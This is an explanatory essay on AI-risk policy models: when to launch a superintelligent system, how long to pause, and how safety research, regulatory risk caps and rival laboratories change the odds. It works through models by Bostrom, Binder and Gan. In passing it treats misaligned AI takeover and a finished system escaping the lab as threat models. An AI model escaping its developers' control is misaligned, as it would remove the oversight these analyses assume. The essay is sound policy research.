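Besides choosing how fast to develop AI, people can choose when to launch the most dangerous system. Suppose engineers could launch a superintelligent system today, and it would either kill everyone or make humanity safe for good. Waiting would give researchers time to improve the odds, but it would also leave people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent. The best launch date therefore depends on how quickly the one-time risk of launching (a step risk) falls and how quickly the risk from waiting (a state risk) accumulates.

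### A rule for the launch date

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites Binder (2021) for a minimal model of this choice. Until the launch at time T, humanity faces a constant background hazard λ. The launch succeeds with probability p(T), which rises as safety work continues. A failure means extinction, and the only aim is to end up safe. The probability of that is

e^(−λT) p(T).

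In terms of cumulative hazard, H = λT − ln p(T). Waiting a little longer raises the first term at the rate λ and lowers the second at the rate p′/p, the proportional growth in the chance of success. It is worth waiting as long as p′/p is larger than λ, and the time to launch comes when

p′/p = λ.

If another year of research would raise the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, the proportional gain is 2.5 percent. Waiting that year makes sense if the background hazard is below about 2.5 percent a year.

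Now suppose the launch risk, q = 1 − p, falls at a steady rate k. Then p′ = kq, and the rule becomes kq/(1 − q) = λ, which gives a threshold for the launch risk:

q* = λ/(λ + k).

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch once the launch risk is down to about 1 percent. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, the threshold is about 9 percent.

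In this model, even a very risky launch is better than none, because a constant background hazard eventually makes extinction certain. That no longer holds if the background hazard will fall without a launch. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation of the Kuznets curve, humanity today has a 65 percent chance of lasting survival without a launch, so launching today with a risk above 35 percent would lower that chance.

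The rule also compares only neighbouring dates. If safety research has stalled but will produce a breakthrough in ten years, p′/p can be below λ today even though a long wait would be best.

### How large is the background hazard?

Estimates of λ differ by a factor of several hundred. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound of one in 870,000 a year covers only natural extinction. Nicholas Stern assumed 0.1 percent a year in order to choose a discount rate. Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the next century includes one in ten from unaligned AI. Without AI, his estimate is about 7 percent for the century, or about 0.08 percent a year, mostly from engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers.

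The table applies the rule to each figure, with a launch risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Source of the background hazard | Hazard per year | Launch once risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction only (upper bound) | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 98 years |
| Ord's estimates without AI | 0.08% | 0.8% | 33 years |
| Stern's assumption | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
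| A much more dangerous world | 1% | 9% | 8 years |

Choosing how long to wait based on the wrong hazard rate can lower humanity's chance of ending up safe. If the true hazard is 0.1 percent a year, an eight-year wait gives a 90 percent chance of safety and a thirty-year wait gives 96 percent. If it is 1 percent a year, the eight-year wait gives 84 percent, but the thirty-year wait gives only 73 percent, which is worse than the 80 percent from launching immediately.

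The natural bound is too low for this purpose, since nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are the main reasons to want protection. But λ should include only dangers that a successful launch would remove. Nuclear war, for example, is a reason to hurry only if an aligned superintelligence could stop it.

Binder also pointed out that governments and companies may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government threatened by nuclear war might estimate its own hazard at close to 1 percent a year even in fairly peaceful times, so it would accept a launch risk of about 9 percent. Sharing safety research can therefore backfire. If a published technique cuts the launch risk from 12 percent to 6 percent, the government will launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent.

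Rivals make the problem worse. If a laboratory thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year that a competitor's launch will kill everyone, it can add this to λ, and its own threshold rises to about a third. The competitor can reason in the same way about the laboratory. Each then has a reason to accept a risk that neither would accept alone. (This example extends Binder's model.)

### Counting the deaths of people alive today

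In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom replaces the danger of extinction with the ordinary danger of dying. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might be able to cure. He therefore compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

He takes a person-affecting perspective, which here means that only the interests of people who already exist count. This differs greatly from *Astronomical Waste*, which also counted the interests of future people.

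His simplest model has two options, launching now or never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x raises average life expectancy if

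(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit is 98.6 percent. If the launch adds only 20 years of life and doesn't improve its quality, the limit is 33 percent.

This limit depends heavily on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year now. If people discount later years at 3 percent, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 present years and an ordinary remaining life about 18. The limit then drops from 97 to about 44 percent. (The paper doesn't give this figure, but it follows from the same assumptions.)

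### How long to wait

When people can also choose the date, they compare the deaths during the wait with the fall in launch risk. Let m₀ be the death rate before the launch, 2.5 percent a year, and m₁ the rate afterwards. Bostrom finds the date that gives existing people the most expected years of life. In the notation used here, it comes when the launch risk has fallen to

q* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

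This is almost Binder's rule, with ordinary death in place of extinction. The small term m₁ appears because people still die after a successful launch, though at a very low rate. If safety work cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 19 percent, compared with about 1 percent if the background hazard is Stern's 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction. So a planner who counts only existing people's years of life would accept about twenty times the launch risk of one who cares only about humanity's survival.

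The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Fall in launch risk per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | 17 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
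| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(The original table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A commenter on the forum LessWrong found the mistake, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction.)

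The waits are short at both ends of the table, where safety research is either very fast or very slow. When it is very fast, the planner should wait until the launch risk falls to about half a percent, which takes only about a year. When it is very slow, waiting hardly reduces the risk while people keep dying, so the planner launches at a much higher risk, 69 percent if progress is 1 percent a year. The longest waits come in between. For a starting risk of 80 percent, the formula gives a maximum wait of about 20 years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 2.5 percent a year.

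The death rate of 2.5 percent is too high for short delays. Bostrom derives it from an average remaining lifespan of 40 years, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a one-year delay would result in less than a third of the deaths assumed in the model. Using 0.75 percent in the formula lowers the threshold from 19 percent to about 6 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait then becomes several years instead of eight months. The correction is smaller for long delays, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

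### Impatience, better lives and caution

Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it removes most of the value of the centuries of extra life but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. With no safety progress, it changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. When safety progress is fast, discounting makes almost no difference because the wait is short anyway.

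If life after the launch would be much better, and not just longer, impatience favors an earlier launch instead of a later one, since every year of waiting postpones the better life. Under the paper's assumptions, with progress of 10 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate lowers the threshold from 19 to 15 percent if the quality of life stays the same, but raises it to 34 percent if life after the launch is so good that present life hardly counts. Even then, immediate launch isn't always best, because people who die in a failed launch never reach the better life.

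Bostrom also accounts for caution by assuming that extra years lose value as a life gets longer, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He also assumes a 3 percent discount rate and that life becomes twice as good after the launch. If a system starts with an 80 percent risk, the planner launches when the risk has fallen to 58 percent if safety improves by 1 percent a year, 21 percent if it improves by 10 percent, and about 4 percent if it improves by 50 percent. The speed of safety research therefore affects the result much more than caution does, but nobody has measured it.

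### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once engineers have built it but not yet released it, researchers can test the real thing and perhaps use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress that soon slows down as researchers solve the easier problems. He illustrates it with these made-up rates (the last column follows from the others):

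| Time after the system exists | Fall in launch risk per year | Share of the risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| Next year | 25% | 52% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| After that | 2% | |

In one scenario the system is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then. The best pause between building the system and releasing it is about nine months if today's risk is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and 2.2 years if it is 80 percent. Many of the best pauses in other scenarios are also 1.3 years, because that is when the fast progress ends.

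A planner who could also speed up development would often do so. In the same scenario with a 20 percent risk, the best plan is to build the system now instead of in five years and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At these rates, the launch risk is about 10.5 percent, compared with about 9.4 percent for the slower plan, but the launch comes four and a half years earlier.

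The strategy works only if the pause happens. A developer that reaches the capability first can pause safely only while it is ahead, and Bostrom writes that any current lead is a matter of months. A pause of more than a year would therefore require competitors, and probably governments, to agree. If the planner hurries and then can't pause, the launch in this example carries the full 20 percent risk. Someone who doubts that companies would stop at the last moment has good reason to prefer slower development from the start, even if they accept every number in the model.

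He describes a pause by the leading developer as relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but might push development into the military or become permanent. An international ban could prevent some of these problems if inspectors could enforce it, though he worries the enforcement might become oppressive. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, he suggests they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers were idle.

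The best length of the pause also depends on how likely people are to die of other causes while they wait. Systems nearly as capable as the paused one might spread new bioweapons or help to start a war. If the death rate doubles when the paused system becomes available, the best pause shrinks from nine months to under four. Better medicine lengthens it. If people became confident that a treatment would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safe launch, since most people alive now would still be alive then.

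With testing, a planner can decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's simulations, the planner is initially unsure whether the system's risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five values in between, and imperfect tests gradually provide evidence. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly. The planner benefits in both scenarios by being able to launch a system that looks safe and hold back one that doesn't. Bostrom notes that the tests have value only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

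### Leaving out future generations

Many critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to its starting point more than to its calculations. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the commenter habryka argued that by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would then probably have died out long ago.

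Bostrom had already said, in reply to an earlier comment, that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. In reply to habryka, he argued that governments act more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that people care less about the future than about the present, but said this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

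Even modest concern for future generations makes the best launch date much later. Another commenter used Bostrom's basic model but assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for all later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, they would launch after 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Every launch in the table above would come at least four years later than Bostrom's date. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, every delay would be at least 28 years.

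People making this sacrifice would give up a great many years, but they would still expect to live for at least 140 years if the starting risk is 80 percent or less. The recommendation to hurry therefore depends on people caring almost nothing about humanity's future, which is a stronger assumption than that they care about themselves first.

### Preferences and consent

Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that even existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives in his paper, but he expects its effects on launch timing to roughly cancel, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He agreed that wanting the world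 not to end would need a separate analysis.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. His main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He admits requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks that anyone who wants to take such a risk should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

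The comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, because a patient can refuse an operation and a failed operation kills only the patient. Bostrom told Kulveit that a patient who has the final say may still want to know the odds, and that analysing the odds doesn't settle who should decide. This is a fair defence of calculating the odds, though it doesn't help people who would refuse the operation but must undergo it with everyone else.

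People would also have good reasons to disagree about the date. Bostrom's formula implies that, with progress of 10 percent a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should accept a launch risk of 48 percent, while someone who expects another 60 years should accept only 13 percent. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and adds that the launch should come earlier if policy gives extra weight to people who are badly off, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

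An average over the whole population can also hide how a risk is shared. One commenter noticed a footnote that lets the risk stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The simplest model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people, as long as the survivors get their 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, and anyone who cares about the future should think the first is even worse, because it probably leaves nobody to rebuild. Bostrom answered that he meant the 97 percent limit only to show when a launch raises life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable, and he pointed out that his later models are more cautious.

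Haggstrom isn't satisfied by such replies. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this analysis now and leaving the one about future generations for later, and he fears that policymakers will take the results literally. Kulveit similarly expected people to repeat the slogans without the assumptions. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, did quote the part of the abstract that names the person-affecting stance, but a reader who doesn't know the term could easily miss how much the stance leaves out. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

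### Does everyone get 1,400 years?

Some commenters thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and one argued that a life expectancy of a billion years would have made immediate launch best in nearly every case. That is true if the only choice is between launching now and never launching, but not if people can choose the date. If people stopped dying altogether after the launch, the threshold with progress of 10 percent a year would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, because once the gain is very large, people mainly want to be alive to receive it.

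A much smaller gain does make a difference. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the same threshold would be about 6 percent. The gain might also go to only a few people. If one person in ten received the treatment and everyone else kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years, and the limit for launching now rather than never would fall from 97 to 77 percent. If only one in a hundred received it, the limit would be 25 percent. (These are extensions of Bostrom's examples.)

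The models also leave out futures worse than death. The commenter cousin_it argued that a launch could succeed for the people who control the AI and leave everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is realistic, p(T) has to be the probability of a good future, not just of survival, and could be much lower.

A breakthrough in extending life might also come without superintelligence. A commenter complained that Bostrom calculates how one would change the best launch date but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would be a reason to wait longer. He gave no probability, but said that medical progress had been slow and that very few people had signed up for cryonics.

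### Could the wait go on for ever?

In the basic model, a planner who counts only living people does eventually launch. The launch threshold depends on the death rate and the speed of safety research, which both stay constant, while the launch risk keeps falling. If the model gives a wait of three years today, running it again next year for the people alive then gives two years. One of the commenters suspected that it would give three years every time, so the planner would never launch, but this overlooks the progress made between runs.

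People might still procrastinate for other reasons. Bostrom mentions that they often care much more about today than tomorrow, so each time the launch date arrives they may put it off again. The decision might also always rest with healthy, middle-aged people who would rather leave the risk for later. He thinks competition would probably prevent these delays, unless a single company or an international body had control.

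### Danger before the launch

Bostrom concedes in a footnote that there may be no single moment of launch, because companies may develop, release and adopt superintelligence bit by bit. He thinks the same considerations should apply to a gradual process. Some of them do, because people who wait still die of other causes and researchers still learn.

But his argument for a late pause assumes that a finished system is harmless until its developers release it. If the system might escape or be stolen, the pause has a state hazard of its own. In the example with a 20 percent starting risk, the first 0.3 years of the pause lower the cumulative hazard of the launch by about 2 percentage points a month, and the following year lowers it by only about a third of a point a month. If keeping the system in the laboratory carries a hazard of 1 percent a month, waiting is still worthwhile for the first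 few months, but the rest of the pause adds more danger than it removes.

In that case, building the system quickly and then pausing would mean having a more dangerous system around during the pause. A developer could avoid this by pausing earlier, with a weaker and less dangerous system, but researchers would then learn less about the system they eventually have to launch.

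## Slowing down so that safety research can lower the hazard

Researchers can also learn while development goes on, and slower development gives them more time to do it before each new model arrives. Gan represents what they learn as a stock of safety knowledge, K, that scales down both kinds of hazard:

λ = [h(A) + k(A)·Ȧ]·e^(−K).

The term in brackets is the same sum of state and step hazard as before. A K of 0.69 halves both hazards, and a K of 1.39 cuts them to a quarter. In the basic version of the model, knowledge never goes out of date, so research done this year also protects people from AI systems that laboratories build next year.

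Without K, slowing down on the way to a fixed level of AI could only raise the total risk or leave it unchanged. Once K is included, a slowdown still adds months of exposure at each level, but more protection is in place by the time each level is reached. Which effect is larger depends on how much a month of safety research achieves.

### The scenario and its numbers

Gan takes his main numbers from *How to Pace the US Frontier*, a proposal that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. They are the group's judgments for a worked example, not measurements. The example begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. It assumes that this takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of permanently losing control. Gan himself added the even split between state and step hazard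 and the assumption that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

Gan also needed a figure for how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project thinks that a "safety-case" regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, would cut the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start. During the pause, safety research continues at its usual rate while computing power stops growing. Development then follows its old path a year late.

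Gan assumed that a year's pause would lower the risk to 40 percent and worked backwards to the research productivity this would require, so the 40 percent figure is not a prediction of the model. A 40 percent risk corresponds to a total cumulative hazard of 0.511. Living with the first model during the pause contributes 0.018 of this, so the year of research has to reduce the hazard after the pause from its full-speed value of 1.386 to 0.493. Each month of research must therefore add 0.086 to K, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

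The next table repeats the calculation with other productivities, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent. (Only the row for the fitted value comes from Gan. The others follow from his equations.)

| Productivity of safety research | Later hazard removed by a year of research | Risk with the 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76% |
| A quarter of the fitted value | 23% | 67% |
| Half | 40% | 57% |
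| Fitted value | 64% | 40% |
| Double | 87% | 17% |

The regime also probably does not resemble an early pause. Gan separately simulates a cap on monthly risk, which is much closer to what the AI Futures Project describes. With the fitted productivity of safety research and a year of delay, the cap lowers the risk only to about 65 percent. Safety research would have to be somewhat more productive than Gan assumes for such a cap to lower the risk to 40 percent.

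### Half speed, with and without extra learning

Suppose development runs at half speed throughout, but researchers know no more about safety when each level of AI arrives than they would have at full speed. The step half of the cumulative hazard stays at 0.693, while the state half doubles to 1.386 because people spend twice as long at each level. The total is 2.08, and the risk rises from 75 to 87.5 percent.

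If safety research instead continues at its usual monthly rate, the final models arrive after 36 months of research rather than 18, and the risk falls to about 43 percent. (Both risk figures apply Gan's equations to a case he doesn't report.) The slowdown is the same in both cases, so the 44-point difference comes entirely from how much safety research is done. A government that slowed AI companies while they cut their safety teams could therefore increase the risk.

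Half speed also does slightly worse than the 12-month pause, even though it delays the end of the takeoff by 18 months, because much of the extra time passes while dangerous models are already running. The pause comes entirely at the beginning, when the model in use is still fairly harmless.

### What one month of delay is worth

Gan turns this comparison into a rule. Suppose a laboratory stops advancing for a month and then continues exactly as it would have. Let σ be the knowledge gained in that month, R the remaining cumulative hazard, and w the state hazard of the current model, after allowing for existing safety knowledge.

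The month's research multiplies everything still ahead by e^(−σ), which is roughly 1 − σ, so it saves about σR. Waiting costs w, because the present model is still in use. There is no step hazard, because nobody is taking a step. The value of the month is therefore

σR − w.

Binder's rule for choosing a launch date balances the same two things, but it uses a single risk at launch instead of a hazard spread over many months.

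At the start of Gan's scenario the saving is 0.119 and the cost about 0.002. The table follows both along the full-speed path. (Gan gives the value at the start, and the rest come from his equations.)

| Month | Hazard still ahead | Saved by a month of research | Cost of waiting | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
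| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a pause turns negative at month 15.9. By then the laboratory is running a dangerous model, and little danger remains that new knowledge could reduce. In this scenario, someone who waits for alarming evidence before calling for a pause may call for one just when pausing has begun to do more harm than good.

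Later months of a long pause are worth less than the first because earlier research has already reduced the hazard ahead. A 12-month pause at the start saves about 0.875, which is 7.5 times what the first month alone saves.

A laboratory can learn faster by moving its research computers to safety work during the pause. In Gan's scenario, this raises safety's share of computing power from 5 to 55 percent. Knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast, because he assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half rises with the square root of safety's share. The first month is then worth 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If the freed computers serve customers instead, learning slows to half its usual rate and pausing helps only until month 14.8.

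The rule also shows how little research has to achieve for an early pause to be worthwhile. At the start, σ only has to exceed w/R, which is 0.0017, or 2 percent of the fitted value. By month 12 it has to reach 17 percent. But this depends heavily on the assumption that the first models are nearly harmless. If the same total danger were spread evenly over the 18 months, the first month of waiting would cost about 0.039 instead of 0.002, and pausing would stop helping after about 12 months. (These thresholds are also calculated from Gan's equations.)

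### What happens after the pause

The 40 percent figure assumes that computing power does not grow during the pause. If it keeps growing and the laboratory uses its normal share for research after the pause, development catches up, and a 12-month pause delays the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months. Researchers lose more than half of the extra time before the most dangerous models arrive, and the risk under Gan's equations is about 52 percent instead of 40.

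The laboratory can avoid this by holding research to its old speed and putting the spare computers to other uses. If it also moves its research computers to safety during the pause, the risk falls to about 15 percent when it keeps to the old speed afterwards, compared with about 20 percent when it rushes. (The second pause starts at month 1.5, which makes little difference.)

Catching up has one benefit in the model, because the laboratory spends less time at dangerous levels. For this reason, a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing. A pause that started after month 12.8 would raise the risk. Gan warns that the rush could instead add risk if step hazard rises faster than speed (ζ above 1). The AI Futures Project similarly worries that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very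 fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

### When it pays to pause later

If safety research is equally productive throughout the takeoff, the best time to pause is at the very beginning, because early knowledge protects people for the whole takeoff. A later pause could be better if researchers learn more from stronger models, as Bostrom expects in his argument for pausing just before a launch, or if what they learn from weak models doesn't apply to strong ones.

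Gan tested both with a 12-month pause in which research computers switch to safety work, after which development resumes at the old speed. In the rows with poor transfer, half of any knowledge is lost between the first level of AI and the last.

| Productivity on the strongest models | Knowledge that carries over | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
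|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

The higher productivity of safety research on stronger models isn't enough by itself to justify waiting to pause. A laboratory that waits nine months gets more from its research, but the research comes too late to reduce the hazard during those months, and the laboratory then pauses with a more dangerous model. Waiting helps noticeably only if knowledge gained early would also become less useful over time.

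Even then, the start date matters less than how well knowledge carries over. Starting at the best time lowers the risk by three points in the last row, whereas losing half of the knowledge roughly doubles the risk in every case. The date matters a little more if the takeoff is slower. With a 36-month takeoff and both changes, waiting until month 26 instead of starting at once lowers the risk by another six points.

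The case for delay also changes if danger continues after the takeoff. In Gan's baseline, finishing the takeoff ends the danger, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help to align its successors, and late delay mainly postpones that. Suppose instead that the final model keeps its state hazard, which falls only as safety research continues. The total hazard remaining at completion is then w/σ, so a month of research removes σ × w/σ = w, which equals the hazard people face during a month of waiting. The value of a month's delay declines to zero at the end of the takeoff but never becomes negative, because people would face that hazard whether or not the laboratory paused. (This follows from Gan's equations for the usual rate of safety research.) Someone who doubts that finishing will make the world safe therefore has a better case for late delay than the baseline suggests.

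### Limiting both the danger and the delay

A regulator might want to promise both that the danger will never exceed some monthly limit and that development will not fall too far behind a foreign rival. The AI Futures Project gives 1 percent a month for each company as an example of such a limit. It estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

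Gan limits the hazard to 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. He also allows each level of AI to arrive at most 12 months late. A regulator can meet both limits only if safety research is productive enough, and Gan calculates the minimum productivity as follows.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is about 57 times the limit. Knowledge therefore has to cut it by a factor of 57, so K must reach ln 57, or about 4.05. If a laboratory put all its computing power into safety, it would learn 2.74 times as fast as usual and add 0.236 to K each month. At that rate it needs 17.2 months to reach 4.05. It has 30 months, the normal 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as the fitted value, even 30 months would be too short.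 No pause, speed limit or change in the order of work could then keep both promises. (That the number 57 appears twice is a coincidence.)

This minimum is generous, since a laboratory that spends 30 months on nothing but safety never builds the final model. Gan also describes a plan that works, in which the laboratory does only safety research for a year. It then develops AI at the old speed, which by then takes only an eighth of its computers, and uses the rest for safety. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value, and at that productivity the total risk is 8 percent. But customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, a plan with 7.5 months of learning would reduce that loss to 4.1 percent. Gan doesn't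 know whether any plan would work if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted value.

A regulator who insists on the limit has to accept longer delays if safety research is less productive. In Gan's simulation, a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay within the limit falls 25 months behind if research is half as productive as the fitted estimate, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive.

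The monthly limit also gives weak protection by itself. A hazard of 0.0492 per month for 30 months produces a 77 percent risk, slightly more than the risk at full speed. The plan with a year of learning does much better only because its hazard stays far below the limit most of the time.

Gan compares several rules, each adjusted to delay development by at most a year. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75 percent risk. A minus sign means the rule adds risk.

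| Rule | Main scenario | Research a quarter as productive | Half of knowledge carries over | State hazard continues after the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers | 58.6 | 15.3 | 47.2 | 64.3 |
| Pause, with research computers moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 41.9 | 55.5 |
| Monthly risk limit | 10.5 | −24.5 | −1.9 | 52.3 |
| Use of older models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | −0.1 | 29.8 |
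| More safety computing, with no delay | 29.1 | 7.4 | 21.3 | 32.9 |

The rules that add safety research early reduce the risk in every column. A monthly limit has no effect until the hazard reaches it, so the limit slows development mostly near the end, when the existing models are already dangerous. The limit works much better if that danger would have continued anyway, or if safety research is more productive than in the main scenario. It lowers the risk by 60 points when research is 1.5 times as productive.

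In the last row, the risk falls without slower development. In his paper on where the computers for safety work should come from, Gan lets the laboratory take them from customers and leaves the speed of development unchanged. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and most of the sacrifice comes early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. For the same sacrifice, the best rule he tested that could also slow research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point, because slower research delays better services too. The case for slowing down is stronger if customers sacrifice more, or if they could make little use of the computers that research frees when the takeoff ends.

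### If the danger is smaller

Many people would put the full-speed risk well below 75 percent. Gan mentions the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median answers of 5 to 10 percent. Gan asks a different question, however, about the risk if a full-speed takeoff happens.

A lower starting risk doesn't change the best time to pause. The hazard still ahead and the hazard of waiting shrink in the same proportion, so the value of another month's pause still turns negative at month 15.9. But each month prevents less risk. If the 12-month pause removes the same proportion of the cumulative hazard, it lowers a risk of 25 percent to about 10, a risk of 10 percent to about 4, and a risk of 5 percent to about 2. The figures for 10 and 5 percent are extensions of Gan's results. A year's delay would prevent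 35 percentage points of risk in his main scenario, but only 3 if the starting risk is 5 percent.

The 57 and 69 percent thresholds also stay the same, but only because Gan tightens the monthly limit as the danger falls. At a starting risk of 5 percent, the limit for the whole industry is 0.0018 a month, about a twenty-seventh of the original. Keeping the original limit would make it much easier to meet but give much weaker assurance of safety.

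Gan reports lost services and risk separately and doesn't say how much loss of services a given reduction in risk would justify. People who accept his model could therefore still disagree about a pause that cuts the risk from 5 to 2 percent. They would have to decide how much a human future is worth, as Jones and Thorstad tried to do.

### Would a year or two be enough?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that slowing down could give researchers an extra year or two for safety work. According to Gan, Amodei meant work on alignment, testing, and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model). Amodei also argued that current models let safety researchers get much more done than they could a few years earlier.

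If development stopped for two years at the start and then followed its old path, the risk in Gan's scenario would fall from 75 to about 18 percent at the fitted research productivity. (Gan doesn't report this case.) At a quarter of that productivity, the risk would be about 58 percent. Gan considers the improvement in research a reason for optimism, but says a regulator can't rely on the numerical estimate. Research could be ten times as productive as in 2023 and still remove very little of the danger from systems that don't exist yet.

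AI that speeds up safety research may also speed up other AI research, and the two are hard to tell apart. Gan tested a case in which a fifth of the computing power assigned to safety also advances capability. In that case, a pause with extra safety work still lowers the risk by 49 points, compared with 55 in the main scenario, but the monthly risk limit now raises it by 24 points. A company could also get around any rule that sets a minimum share for safety by relabeling ordinary research as safety research.

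Gan's results on timing weaken the case for saving the delay for later generations of models, when research may be more productive. Even a threefold rise in productivity didn't favor waiting unless early knowledge also faded. Researchers would therefore need to know how much of what they learn from one generation still works on the next. They could start measuring that now by testing methods developed on older models on newer ones.

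The length of the delay is harder to defend. If a rival needs about a year to catch up, one country can't delay for two years without losing its lead, unless the rival slows down too. Gan's model of a single laboratory represents the rival only through the 12-month limit, and assumes the laboratory obeys whatever rule the regulator chooses.

### When several developers are dangerous

If any one of several developers can cause the catastrophe, their hazards add up. Three companies that each stay at 1.6 percent a month create a total hazard of about 0.049 a month. Over a year, each company alone has about an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 45 percent. A company can therefore truthfully report a fairly small risk even when the industry as a whole is very dangerous.

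*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how this affects the incentive to slow down. In the paper, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to use for research. A laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys all three.

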